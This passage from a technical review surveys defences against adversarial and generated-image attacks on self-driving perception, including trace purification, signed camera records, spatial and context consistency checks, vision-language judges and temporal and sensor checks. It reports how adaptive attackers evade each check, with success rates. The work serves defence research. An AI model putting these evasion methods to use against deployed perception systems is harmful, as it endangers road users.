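The team tried to purify the attacked images by re-rendering them with the generator that had produced the fake ones, but in most settings the detectors' accuracy stayed near 50%. As in MIRAGE, the search had already favoured changes that survive a similar process. Purification also reduced accuracy on images without any attack, to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE, because it erases the small residuals that distinguish photographs from generated images. A car that purifies its camera frames would therefore have to look for traces first.

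Adversarial training had mixed results. AEROBLADE has no classifier to train, so the test covered the other two.

| Generator | DIRE, clean | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², clean | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

The paper attributes the failures to the small size of the reconstruction residual. It measures how far an attack moves a detector's features relative to their original size. For DIRE this ratio was about 0.9, so the change was almost as large as the original residual. LaRE²'s features moved less, especially on FLUX images.

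The 90.3% for LaRE² on FLUX is an exception to the paper's conclusion that standard defences barely help, although it comes from a single type of attack. Full adversarial training might improve on the zeros for DIRE, because the team saved computation by training it on changes to its residuals instead of changes to the pixels.

*TruFor* and *TGIF2* did not test their localisers against an attacker optimising against them. TruFor is a neural network with public code, so a white-box attacker could include its anomaly map in the search for a misleading image, as Carlini and Wagner did with other detectors. A less skilled attacker can re-render the finished frame by passing it through a generator, which sharply reduced TruFor's F1.

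### Semantic edits that evade detectors of generated images

An attacker can also evade trace checks without adding noise to the finished image. *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection in an Evolving Threat Landscape* (Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack on eight published detectors that the attacker could not access or even query. The attacker built a substitute detector on a vision foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that can be adapted to particular tasks. The attacker then adjusted an image generator until its output misled the substitute, and used a text prompt to request a visible edit, such as lipstick on a face.

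All eight detectors became much less accurate. Those that look for patterns in an image's frequencies were the most vulnerable. Detectors built on foundation models were more robust, particularly if the foundation model had more training data than the attacker's model. Adversarial training also helped, though Abdullah and colleagues regard it as a temporary measure.

Something other than the lipstick may have fooled the detectors, because adjusting the generator can alter fine detail anywhere in the image, much as the blending weights did in the face attacks by Qiu and colleagues. The tests also used fully synthetic images, so they don't measure how often detectors would miss an inpainted segment in a street scene.

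Attackers may get past a detector without trying to. Users have published more than 3,000 customised versions of Stable Diffusion. For sixteen of these versions, the share of generated images that the eight detectors caught fell by as much as 54% on average.

### Painted roads and signed photographs

A photograph of a painted road, such as one with MIRAGE patterns copied onto it in chalk, contains no generation trace. The total variation distance between the traces in attacked and clean frames is therefore zero, and no detector that relies on traces alone can do better than guessing.

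A signed capture record has the same limit, though it is much stronger against edited files. The camera computes a short summary of the image data and signs it with a secret key held in its hardware. The receiving computer recomputes the summary and checks the signature with the matching public key. If even one pixel has changed since signing, the check fails. This method needs no training data and works whichever generator the attacker used. Knowing how it works doesn't help an attacker who lacks the key. The record should include a time or frame number, or an attacker could replay an old frame with a valid signature.

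Legitimate processing breaks the signature too. If the car resizes or compresses a frame, it must check the signature first, or the component that makes the change must sign the result. An attacker who extracts the key, or alters the data before the camera signs it, gets a valid record for a false image.

For a car's own cameras, signatures are therefore a better defence against edited frames than any of the localisers above. Trace checks remain useful where the defender does not control the camera, for example when screening images that others supply for maps or training data.

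The record shows only which camera took the image and that the file has not been changed, so it would still be valid if the camera had photographed a painted road or a screen. To detect the paint, a defender has to look for inconsistencies in what the frame depicts, such as a shadow that falls towards the sun.

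## Consistency within a single image

A painted road carries no trace of a generator, but it may still contradict the rest of the image. A consistency check compares two readings that should agree and raises an alarm if they don't. Researchers have mainly tried two versions on single images. The spatial check runs a segmentation model on overlapping pieces of the image and compares its labels for the shared pixels. The context check tests whether the detected objects belong together. For example, a stop sign belongs with a crosswalk but not with a boat. Both checks work only if the attacker changes one reading without changing the other to match. Neither depends on where the pixels came from, so both could in principle catch physical attacks as well as edited files.

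### Segmenting the same pixels twice

A segmentation model uses the surroundings of a pixel to decide its label. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, found that noise computed for a whole frame loses much of its effect when the model receives only a piece of that frame. Their check has four steps:

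1. Choose a random patch of 512 by 512 pixels, and a second patch of the same size shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction.
2. Segment each patch separately.
3. Compute the mIoU between the two sets of labels for the area that the patches share.
4. Repeat this for K pairs of patches, up to 50, and average the results. Raise an alarm if the average is below a threshold chosen on clean images.

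The two patches share between 77% and 88% of their area, so on a clean image the model processes nearly the same surroundings twice and assigns nearly the same labels.

Xiao and colleagues also measured disagreement pixel by pixel. If V_j is the share of patches in which the model gives a pixel the label j, the entropy of that pixel is

H = −Σ V_j log V_j

The entropy is 0 if every patch yields the same label, and 0.69 if half yield "road" and half yield "car". In clean images, the high values lie along object outlines, where labels are uncertain. Attacked images had higher entropy. A map of these values could help localise an attack, but the detection results in the paper are for whole images.

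The test used 500 street images from Cityscapes, 500 from the driving collection BDD100K, two segmentation models and two white-box attacks, DAG and Houdini. The attacks added faint noise until the model produced a label map of the attacker's choice, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or a single flat colour. On Cityscapes, the AUC was 1.00 with five or more pairs of patches. With one pair, it was between 0.92 and 0.97 for Houdini.

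For comparison, Xiao and colleagues tried a simpler check that blurs the image and compares the segmentations before and after. It worked about as well against attackers who did not account for it.

### Where blurring failed and patches held

The two checks performed very differently once the attacker knew about them. To get past the blur, the attacker added it as an extra layer in front of the segmentation model and searched for noise that still worked after blurring. To get past the patches, the attacker drew K new random patches at every step of the search and adjusted the noise to work on all of them and on the whole frame. The table gives the AUC on BDD100K for one of the two models when the attacker's target was the label map of a real road scene without cars.

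| Check | DAG, not adapted | Houdini, not adapted | DAG, adapted | Houdini, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light blur | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Medium blur | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Strong blur | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 1 pair of patches | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With the strongest blur, almost every adapted Houdini image appeared more consistent than the clean images. On Cityscapes, the blur check also fell to 0 for the cartoon target, while the spatial check stayed at about 1.00. With 50 pairs of 512-pixel patches, the spatial check's lowest value was 0.93, for the cartoon target on the other BDD100K model.

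Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible patches. With their settings, a Cityscapes frame contains roughly 630 million pairs of patches. But patches a few pixels apart are almost identical, so the attacker does not have to deal with each pair separately. Carlini and Wagner defeated the randomised dropout detector by attacking several fixed versions of it at once. The attack on random patches used a similar idea but failed, which counts in favour of the spatial check.

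However, the attack may have been too weak. Tramèr and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if an adaptive attack does no better than an ordinary one, and that happened here in several settings. For one Cityscapes model, with a single pair of patches of random size, the AUC was 0.88 to 0.91 against ordinary attacks and 0.90 to 0.97 against adaptive ones. The search ran for about 300 steps, three times the average for an ordinary attack, and the typical change per pixel value could not exceed 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 1. The attack also had the difficult goal of forcing a complete false label map onto the frame and every patch. Halmosi and Jelasity showed that other segmentation models were less robust than claimed, but they did not re-test the spatial check. Its result has not been overturned, but the evidence is a single adaptive attack from 2018 by the team that designed the defence.

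On BDD100K, Xiao and colleagues set one threshold so that at least 95% of clean images passed. If the remaining 5% raised alarms in a car, there would be 30 false alarms a minute at ten frames a second. The check also adds computation, because fifty pairs of patches contain 12.5 times as many pixels to segment as a Cityscapes frame. Five pairs contain 1.25 times as many, and detection with five was nearly as accurate in these tests.

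### Why a generated car would pass

Most of the target label maps in these experiments looked nothing like a street. Besides the cartoon and the flat colour, they included the text "ECCV 2018" and a set of coloured strips. The check also caught attacks that aimed at a real road scene, because it measures whether the labels are stable, not whether they make sense. All the attacks used pixel noise that depended on the exact crop.

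They also changed the labels across most of the frame. An attacker who wants to remove one pedestrian would leave a much weaker signal. Suppose the pedestrian covers 4,000 pixels in front of a wall that covers 40,000, and the model labels the pedestrian correctly in one patch but as wall in the other. Xiao and colleagues average the IoU over the classes that appear in both readings, so the pedestrian class drops out if there is no other pedestrian. The only remaining effect is that the IoU for the wall falls to 40,000/44,000, or 0.91. With ten classes, this lowers the mIoU by 0.009. For a pedestrian at the centre of a Cityscapes frame, only about three in ten overlaps would include the spot, so the average over all overlaps would fall by about 0.003. Ordinary disagreement along the outlines of objects could easily hide that. Scoring each pixel by its entropy would avoid the dilution but would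 create many more chances for a false alarm.

Xiao and colleagues did not test semantic or generative attacks, so we can only infer how the check would handle them. A coherent generated car has wheels, windows and a shadow, and moving the patch by 32 to 64 pixels changes none of these. The model should therefore label it "car" in both patches, as it does with a real car. A threshold strict enough to flag the generated car would flag real cars too. The same applies to a painted line or a wet patch of road that the model cannot distinguish from a real one.

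The inference is less secure if the attack depends on fine adjustments, as the face edits by Qiu and colleagues did. Such adjustments might stop working when the crop changes, and the check would then detect the attack. The check might also detect a generated car that makes the model miss a pedestrian next to it, if one patch contains the car and the other does not. But with shifts of at most 64 pixels, most pairs of patches contain both the car and the pedestrian or neither. Smaller patches would separate them more often, but Xiao and colleagues avoided those because they reduce segmentation accuracy even on clean images.

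A defender can also check an image for consistency by running two tasks on it. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object separately. Its score is the share of all detected objects on which the two models agree in both location and label. Noise aimed at the detector lowers this score sharply because the segmentation model still finds the real objects. Both models would probably detect a convincing generated car and agree on its location and label, for the same reason that it would look alike in two patches.

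### Learning what belongs together

A false object can be stable and still be in the wrong place. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a stop sign that an attacker has altered so that an object detector labels it a speed limit sign. Stop signs tend to stand near crossings, stop lines and street nameplates, so a speed limit sign there is suspicious. The paper's system, SCEME, learns these patterns from clean photographs.

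SCEME works with Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. SCEME connects each region to all the others and to the scene as a whole, and updates the region's features with information from them. Two small networks carry out the update, one for the other regions and one for the scene. Each network has two gates, which are lists of numbers that control how much of the old features to keep and how much they should influence the new ones. The region's context profile consists of its own features r and the four gates:

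x = [r, γ_u1, γ_u2, γ_r1, γ_r2]

The profile therefore describes the region and how its surroundings affect it. It can reflect whether neighbouring regions of one object agree, which objects appear together and at what distance and size, and how well an object fits the background and the whole scene.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate autoencoder for each class on the profiles of clean regions. An autoencoder trained only on aeroplanes reconstructs the profile of an aeroplane well and that of a horse badly. For each region in a new image, SCEME uses the autoencoder that matches the label from Faster R-CNN. The altered stop sign goes to the autoencoder for speed limit signs, which reconstructs its profile with a large error, so SCEME flags the region. SCEME uses an additional autoencoder for the background to detect objects that an attacker has hidden. Because each region receives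 its own score, SCEME also shows where in the image the attack is.

The experiments used everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes and an average of 2.3 objects per image, and COCO, which has 80 classes and an average of 7.7. The attackers had white-box access to the object detector and used noise inside a single box, or patterns that imitated stickers, to try to make it misclassify an object, miss one or detect a false one. The AUC for detecting these attacks was above 0.95 in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset, goal and method. The lowest was 0.869, for noise that created a false object on PASCAL VOC. An attack detector that does not use context, but compares the model's output before and after simplifying the image, had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.78.

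Context contributed less to these results than one might expect. With only the region's own features r, the autoencoders reached AUCs between 0.81 and 0.98, and adding the gates raised the AUC by at most 0.08. Although the features contain some context, since each depends on a wide area of the image, much of the detection seems to come from a mismatch between the region's features and its label. A well-made generated object would have features that match its label, so the check would have to depend on the surroundings alone.

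For 1,000 altered stop signs from COCO, the gates made more difference when the threshold was strict.

| Clean regions flagged | Stop signs caught, features only | Stop signs caught, full profile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 54% |
| 1% | 64% | 74% |
| 10% | 91% | 93% |

These false-positive rates are per region. If a frame contains 20 regions and their errors are independent, a rate of 0.1% per region produces a false alarm in about 2% of clean frames, or about 12 a minute at ten frames a second. At that setting, the check still misses nearly half of the altered signs.

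### An attacker who changes the surroundings as well

The attackers in these tests knew the detector but did not try to evade the autoencoders. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), which shares several authors with SCEME, gave the attacker full knowledge of both. The attacker looked for noise that produced the wrong label and made every context profile in the image look normal. The noise could cover the whole image but change each pixel value by at most 10 on the scale of 0 to 255. *ADC* set the threshold so that the check flagged 10% of clean images.

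They report a fooling rate, the share of attempts that mislead the detector, and a bypass rate, the share of those successful attempts that also pass the check. Multiplying the two gives the overall success rate. These are the results on PASCAL VOC:

| Goal | Attacker | Fooling rate | Bypass rate | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassify an object | ignores the check | 97.0% | 19.9% | 19% |
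| Misclassify an object | adapts | 88.6% | 90.5% | 80% |
| Hide an object | ignores the check | 98.6% | 30.1% | 30% |
| Hide an object | adapts | 98.6% | 87.2% | 86% |
| Create a false object | ignores the check | 90.5% | 43.6% | 39% |
| Create a false object | adapts | 68.2% | 96.4% | 66% |

The check stopped most misclassification attacks that ignored it, but few that were adapted to evade it. The adapted noise misled the detector less often because it also had to satisfy the autoencoders, except when the goal was to hide an object. Even so, adapting the attacks raised their overall success at misclassification on COCO from 11% to 73%. The threshold used in these tests flagged 10% of clean frames, which would mean one false alarm every second in a car. A threshold that flagged fewer clean frames would let even more attacks through.

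Keeping the networks secret would not have helped much. A grey-box attacker, who knew the design of the check but trained a copy of the whole system on other photographs, still succeeded in 81% of misclassification attempts on PASCAL VOC. The defender's and attacker's photographs came from similar collections, which probably made the copy more accurate than it would be in practice.

Confining the attacker to the target object was more effective. Overall attack success fell from 80% to 59% for misclassification and from 66% to 33% for false objects, but only from 86% to 79% for hiding. The bypass rates barely changed, so the check did not catch a noticeably larger share of the attacks that misled the detector. Success fell because the attacker more often failed to produce the intended error. Some of those failures may come from having fewer pixels to change rather than from having to evade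 the check. Yin and colleagues give no matching figures for a confined attacker who ignores the check, so the two effects can't be separated. The result still matters for physical attacks, where someone may be able to paint a sign but not the whole street.

On COCO, the attacks also tended to succeed less often in images with more objects. Yin and colleagues suspect that it is harder to keep many objects consistent with a false one. The result is encouraging for driving, since city streets are usually crowded, but neither dataset consists of street scenes.

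One published example shows how loosely the check captures context. The attacker wanted the detector to label a parked car as a television, and the adapted noise also made the detector label part of the car park as a table. A person would find a television on a table in a car park absurd, but the combination passed because the autoencoders had learned that televisions and tables go together.

A semantic attack might not need this technique, because a generated car in a row of parked cars already fits its context, as does a shadow beside a building. An object detector does not usually report shadows or wet asphalt, so a check that uses only the detected objects cannot be applied to them. SCEME's profiles include the background, so they might reflect such a change indirectly, but neither study tested this.

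### Attacking without access to the victim

Simpler context checks use only the list of labels. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) turns the detector's output into a sentence-like description, hides one object at a time and has a language model predict it from the rest. If the scene contains a traffic signal and other signs of a street, "bus" is a much more likely prediction than "boat". The method works with any detector because it doesn't use the detector's internal features.

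Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, attacked an even simpler check, which accepts a list of labels only if every pair of them has appeared together in the training photographs. If an attacker makes the detector label a crosswalk as a boat, a stop sign next to it exposes the attack, because no training photograph contains both a boat and a stop sign. The attacker therefore makes the detector label the stop sign as water too. Cai and colleagues choose the false labels for all the objects in advance, using one table of which labels appear together and another of which label changes usually work. They prepare the noise on their own detector and submit the image once, without seeing the victim's output.

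The test used 500 PASCAL VOC images with two to six objects each. The noise was generated with Faster R-CNN and used to attack three other detectors. An attack counted as a success if the attacked detector gave the target object the chosen label and its complete list of labels for the image passed the consistency check.

| Largest change per pixel value | False labels chosen at random | False labels chosen to fit together |
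|---|---|---|
| 10 of 255 | 14–18% | 23–28% |
| 30 of 255 | 27–31% | 49–57% |
| 50 of 255 | 25–30% | 51–62% |

Choosing labels that fit together roughly doubled the success rate at the two larger noise limits. Those limits are well above the common limit of 8, and people could probably see changes that large. With a limit of 10, the attack failed about three times in four. It succeeded 71% of the time at the same limit when the attacker had white-box access to the victim, so getting the noise to work on an unfamiliar detector was harder than passing the check.

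Cai and colleagues assumed that the attacker's table of label pairs matched the victim's, which they acknowledge is rarely true in practice. Their check also ignores how objects relate in size and position. SCEME's profiles include these relations, so an attack that evades their check would not necessarily evade SCEME.

### Vision-language models as judges of context

A vision-language model has learned from far more varied scenes than a set of autoencoders, so it might recognise that a television does not belong in a car park. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judgement on 97,722 COCO photographs, in each of which a diffusion model had replaced one object with an object from a randomly chosen class. Three large vision-language models judged whether the new object's location and size were plausible and whether it could appear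 with the other objects.

All three models reached the same verdict on 73,929 images and disagreed on the remaining quarter. They judged 64,879 of the new objects out of context and 9,050 in context. On a sample of 1,000 images, human annotators agreed with the joint verdict 95.1% of the time. The models did well, but the task was easier than detecting an attack, because a random class usually produces an obvious misfit. Even so, 12% of the objects fitted in by chance, and an attacker would choose the object deliberately. Yang and colleagues also note that newer generators such as FLUX are worse at producing objects that do not fit the scene, which helps an attacker who wants the object to fit.

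The best of the three judges has 72 billion parameters and is too slow for practical use. Yang and colleagues therefore trained three models of 3 billion parameters each, one for each criterion, to imitate it. They then ran these models on 2,000 unaltered COCO photographs, where every object counts as in context.

| Criterion | Agreement with the large model on edited photographs | Clean objects flagged |
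|---|---|---|
| Size | 65.9% | 16.8% |
| Location | 75.4% | 8.6% |
| Appearing together | 79.9% | 13.0% |

An alarm based only on implausible size would go off about 100 times a minute at ten frames a second, even if it checked only one object per frame, which makes it unusable as a detector in a car. Context worked better as an additional clue. Yang and colleagues multiplied the scores of trace localisers such as TruFor and CAT-Net by five wherever a vision-language model found an object of odd size or in an odd place, and localisation improved. They left out the third criterion because it cannot show which object is false. For example, if an image contains only an apple and a traffic light, either could be the false one.

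The edits in that collection did not have to mislead a perception model or the judges, so the results don't show how well the judges would do against adaptive attackers. An attacker could include a vision-language model in the search, as Yin and colleagues did with the autoencoders. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes printed patches as a major concern for driving systems built on vision-language models. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) adds that attacks on these models can distort their reasoning without obvious anomalies in the pixels, and that running the models continuously in a vehicle is expensive.

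Some evidence suggests that vision-language models are harder to mislead than conventional networks. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) adapted these models to recognise traffic signs, keep to the lane and detect vehicles. Under attacks unseen in training, their performance dropped by less than 8% on average, compared with 33% to 74% for conventional networks, though such attacks are an easier test than adaptive ones. The team also explored running the models alongside a car's existing perception models.

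Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, examined attackers who know the detector. Their method compares an image with general text prompts and gives a small classifier the pattern of matches and a measure of how much that pattern changes when the image is slightly altered. It performed strongly on the attacks it was trained on and kept much of that performance on others. However, it protects the vision-language model from adversarial inputs and does not judge whether the objects in a street scene belong together.

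*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2024) describes HUDSON, which converts the output of a car's perception system into text and has a language model search the text for inconsistencies. The researchers rejected models that process images because an adaptive attacker could mislead both the perception system and the model checking it with the same pattern. With text as the only input, the attacker can influence only the values in the description, such as an object's type, speed or position. This blocks noise aimed at the language model, but a false object with plausible values would still produce a plausible description.

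In simulated drives with 33 attack set-ups, HUDSON detected 83.3% of attacks with GPT-4, 73.6% with Gemma and 63.6% with Llama. With GPT-4, only about half of the explanations were about an object's location or whether it fit the scene. The other half were about changes over time, such as a stop sign that turned into a speed limit sign as the car approached, which a check on a single image cannot detect.

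## Consistency over time, with physics and between sensors

An attacker who controls a whole image can make its parts agree with each other, which is how Yin and colleagues got past a context check. But a car also has earlier frames, its own speed, the time of day and often a second sensor. Any of these observations that the attacker did not control still reflects the real street, so a false scene passes a check against it only if the scene happens to fit. Adding such an observation can raise the total variation distance, which sets the upper limit on how well any detector can perform.

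The extra observation must also provide information about the false part of the scene. A speedometer is hard to tamper with, but it can't help a car decide whether a dark patch on the asphalt is a shadow.

### Predicting one frame from another

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, extended their work on spatial consistency from single images to video. Their check uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved between two frames. It has four steps:

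1. Estimate the flow from an earlier frame to the current one.
2. Add a little random noise to the flow, and shift the pixels of the earlier frame accordingly. The result is a pseudo-frame, a prediction of the current frame made from old pixels.
3. Run the perception model on the pseudo-frame and on the current frame.
4. Raise an alarm if the two outputs differ too much.

The defender can repeat this with several earlier frames. Against noise attacks on segmentation, object detection and human pose estimation, the AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 whether the defender used one, three or five earlier frames.

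The AUC was nearly as high when the attacker had altered the earlier frames too, so the check did not depend on unaltered frames. It more likely worked because the noise was fragile. Noise computed for one frame loses its effect once the flow has shifted its pixels, much as noise computed for a whole frame loses its effect on a crop. Results with stronger noise fit this explanation. When Xiao and colleagues raised the limit per pixel value from 2 to 32 on the scale of 0 to 255, the AUC for object detection with one earlier frame fell from 0.98 to 0.84. With five frames it fell only to 0.95. A generated car or a wet patch of road is far less fragile than noise and would probably survive the shift, so these results are weak evidence of how well the check detects semantic attacks.

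Xiao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who searched for noise e that minimises

ℓ(g(x_t + e)) + Σ ℓ(g(x̂_i))

Here g is the perception model, x_t is the current frame, and x̂_i is the pseudo-frame built from the i-th earlier frame. The loss ℓ falls as the output approaches the attacker's target. The attacker averaged the second term over 30 random draws of the flow noise at each step, and the detection rate stayed almost the same. But e changes only the current frame, and the pixels of a pseudo-frame come from earlier frames, so this attacker could influence a pseudo-frame only by distorting the flow. An attacker with access to the video stream could change all the frames together, which would be a harder test.

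The measure used for object detectors can miss added or relabelled objects. For each box in the pseudo-frame, it takes the largest overlap with any box in the current frame, regardless of label, and then averages these overlaps. Suppose the earlier frame was clean and contained ten objects, and all the boxes line up perfectly. If an attack hides a pedestrian in the current frame, the score drops from 1.0 to about 0.9. If it adds a false car, the score stays at 1.0 because the average covers only boxes in the pseudo-frame. The score also stays at 1.0 if a stop sign becomes a speed limit sign in the same place. To detect these changes, a defender would have to compare the boxes in both directions and include their labels.

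The check takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, so only the faster versions could keep up with ten frames a second.

### A pattern that stays on the road

A pattern chalked on the asphalt stays consistent over time because it is physically part of the scene. Optical flow moves it along with the road, so it also appears in the pseudo-frame, where the perception model can make the same mistake as in the actual frame. Man, Muller and colleagues make a similar objection to AdvIT in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, arguing that a patch designed to work on many images keeps the flow consistent.

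A physical pattern might still cause a contradiction if it works only from certain distances. For example, a lane divider might disappear from the map when the car is 20 metres away and return at 12. But perception models also lose and regain real lane markings as a car approaches, so the threshold would have to allow for that. The maps that Wang and colleagues published from their chalk trials each show a single moment, so they don't show how long the errors lasted.

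Edited video is a more promising target for consistency checks. MIRAGE searches for each moment's images separately, so a shadow might change shape or jump between frames. Wang and colleagues suggest that VAD, the driving model they attacked without using its weights, gained some protection from processing several frames. Images made to inject false boundaries moved its planned path by 0.45 m on average, about the same as the pixel-bounded attack (0.44 m). Wang and colleagues did not compare VAD with a single-frame version, so their explanation is a guess.

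An attacker can also aim for smooth video from the start. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) presents a diffusion attack on video models that scored best for smooth motion and lack of flicker among the attacks it compared. These scores show that using a diffusion model doesn't have to cause flicker, but they measure video quality, and a smooth video could still fail AdvIT's comparison of outputs.

### Checking motion against class

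A tracker follows an object through a video and outputs a sequence of boxes, while an object detector outputs the object's class. In 2023, Man and colleagues presented PercepGuard, which tests whether the class fits the boxes. A small recurrent network, which processes the boxes one at a time, predicts the class from their positions, heights and widths alone. If its prediction differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

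If the detector labels an object in the middle of the frame as a person, the object could be a pedestrian crossing in front of a stationary car or a vehicle ahead with a patch on its back. A single frame may not be enough to tell which. Over several frames, a crossing pedestrian moves to one side, while a vehicle ahead stays near the centre.

On the BDD100K driving videos, PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of tracked objects. If a car tracks ten objects and the errors are independent, PercepGuard would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Accuracy levelled off after four or five frames. The test videos had five frames a second, so five frames covered most of a second. Man and colleagues give the time as 0.17 seconds, which assumes 30 frames a second. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so PercepGuard may not be as accurate in that time.

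The attackers had white-box access and tried to make the detector label a car as a person. They used patches of different sizes on 416 by 416 pixel images. The adaptive attackers also tried to make the bounding boxes move and change shape as a person's would. In the last row, they could alter everything except the sky, as if with a very powerful projector.

| Altered area | Attacker | Objects misclassified | Misclassified objects detected |
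|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 pixels | ignores the check | 83% | 99.6% |
| 20 × 20 pixels | adapts | 73% | 98.7% |
| 60 × 60 pixels | ignores the check | 93% | 100% |
| 60 × 60 pixels | adapts | 88% | 86% |
| Over half the image | adapts | 88% | 42% |

How well the check works therefore depends on how much of the scene the attacker controls. An attacker limited to a small patch on the car will find it hard to shift the car's bounding box, but one who could alter half the image evaded detection more often than not. A semantic attack that re-renders the whole frame can alter at least that much of the image.

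The check cannot detect many semantic attacks. A hidden pedestrian or a missing road boundary has no track to test. A generated parked car passes if it moves through the video as a real parked car would. Man and colleagues expect the check to catch some false objects, such as a stop sign shown on a screen carried by a truck, because the sign moves with the truck.

*VOGUES* describes a related check that estimates the components of each object and tests whether they behave consistently over time. The check detected 96.8% of attacks on average, with a false-positive rate of 3.3%. Adaptive attackers needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. That is an obstacle for noise attacks, but less of one for semantic attacks, which have no fixed limit on the strength of the change.

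### Shadows and vanishing points

Physical laws also constrain a scene. Lines that are parallel in the world, such as the edges of a straight road, generally meet at a vanishing point when extended in a photograph. The sun is so far away that its rays are practically parallel, so upright posts on flat ground cast parallel shadows. In the photograph, those shadows must all point to the same spot on the horizon.

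For example, a camera is mounted 1.5 m above a flat road, facing straight ahead, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A point on the road X metres to the right and Z metres ahead appears 1,000X/Z pixels to the right of centre and 1,500/Z pixels below the horizon. The image shows three posts 10 m ahead. Two are real, and each casts a shadow that ends 2.5 m to the right of its base and 5 m farther from the camera. An image generator added the third.

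| Post | Foot of the post in the image | Tip of its shadow | Where the line meets the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, 4 m to the left | 400 left, 150 below | 100 left, 100 below | 500 right |
| Real, 2 m to the right | 200 right, 150 below | 300 right, 100 below | 500 right |
| Generated, straight ahead | centre, 150 below | 100 right, 100 below | 300 right |

The tip of the third shadow should be 167 pixels to the right of centre, not 100. Its direction on the ground is wrong by about 10 degrees, which a person might easily overlook.

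The two real shadows are the independent observation. They stay unchanged when an attacker edits one segment, but re-rendering the whole frame lets the attacker redraw them to match. The sun's true position is much harder to change. In the example, the shadows point 27 degrees to the right of the car's heading, so if the car is driving north, the sun must be in the south-southwest. The car can compare this direction with the one it calculates from the date, the time and its location.

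The check proposed by Wang and colleagues would restrict an adaptive attacker but not stop one, because the attacker can also calculate the sun's position and search only among shadows that fall in the right direction. It would also pass a real shadow cast by a board that someone had put up beside the road. A painted shadow is easier to catch because it stays in place while the sun moves about 15 degrees across the sky every hour.

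Such a check cannot assess many road patterns. Wet asphalt and stains cast no shadow, and the object casting a real shadow, such as a tree, may be out of view. The MIRAGE patterns used for the chalk drawings were faint surface markings, not the shadows of identifiable objects.

### Do generators make these mistakes?

Forensic researchers used inconsistent shadows to expose edited photographs before diffusion models existed, as in a 2013 method by Kee, O'Brien and Farid. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), who cite this method in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, looked for similar errors in generated images by training three classifiers that never received the pixels. One received the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines in the image, and the third a perspective field, which estimates how each pixel is oriented relative to the horizon and vanishing points.

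They trained these classifiers on real photographs and on images generated by Kandinsky 3. For the hardest tests, they selected real and generated images that an ordinary pixel classifier could not tell apart (AUC of about 0.5). The outdoor photographs came from the street-scene collections BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas. On the selected outdoor images, the perspective classifier had an AUC of 0.84. On a mixture of indoor and outdoor images, the perspective and shadow classifiers reached 0.80.

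The classifiers also worked on images from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not on those from DeepFloyd. Of 5,249 outdoor images from Stable Diffusion XL, the perspective classifier detected 85%, the line classifier 81% and the shadow classifier 59%. All three missed only 3% of the images, but a system that flagged an image whenever at least one classifier did would also flag more real photographs than any one classifier alone.

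Sarkar and colleagues conclude that generators do not fully reproduce projective geometry. Their examples include pedestrians whose shadows point in different directions, but the AUCs alone don't prove that such errors caused the detections. A generator that overuses certain camera angles would also produce an unusual distribution of lines, even if every line were geometrically correct. In a further test, simple statistics of the geometric features did better than chance, but not as well as the trained classifiers.

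Most of the images were generated from scratch. For inserted objects, the evidence is a few published composites in which the shadow classifier highlighted shadows falling in impossible directions. MIRAGE keeps the true road layout and runs only the last 6 of 20 denoising steps, so the road's vanishing points should change very little.

Sarkar and colleagues tested generators from 2023 and suspected that more training data alone would not remove the errors. Their figures don't measure how often generators from 2025 or 2026 make these errors. A defender would have to repeat the test on current models and also test against attackers who include the geometric classifiers in their search, which the study did not do.

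### What a second sensor adds

The adaptive attack on PercepGuard was easy when one car followed another at a steady speed. The box around the leading car hardly moved, so the attacker could leave it in place and only had to make it tall and narrow, like the box around a pedestrian. Checking the box against the following car's own speed reveals the attack, because no pedestrian stays ten metres ahead of a car driving at 30 miles an hour.

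Man and colleagues therefore also gave the recurrent network the car's own velocity, from a wheel-speed sensor, and the other object's velocity relative to the car, from lidar or radar. They trained and tested this version in the driving simulator Carla and let the attacker control different combinations of sensors. The patches were 60 by 60 pixels, and all the attacks were adaptive.

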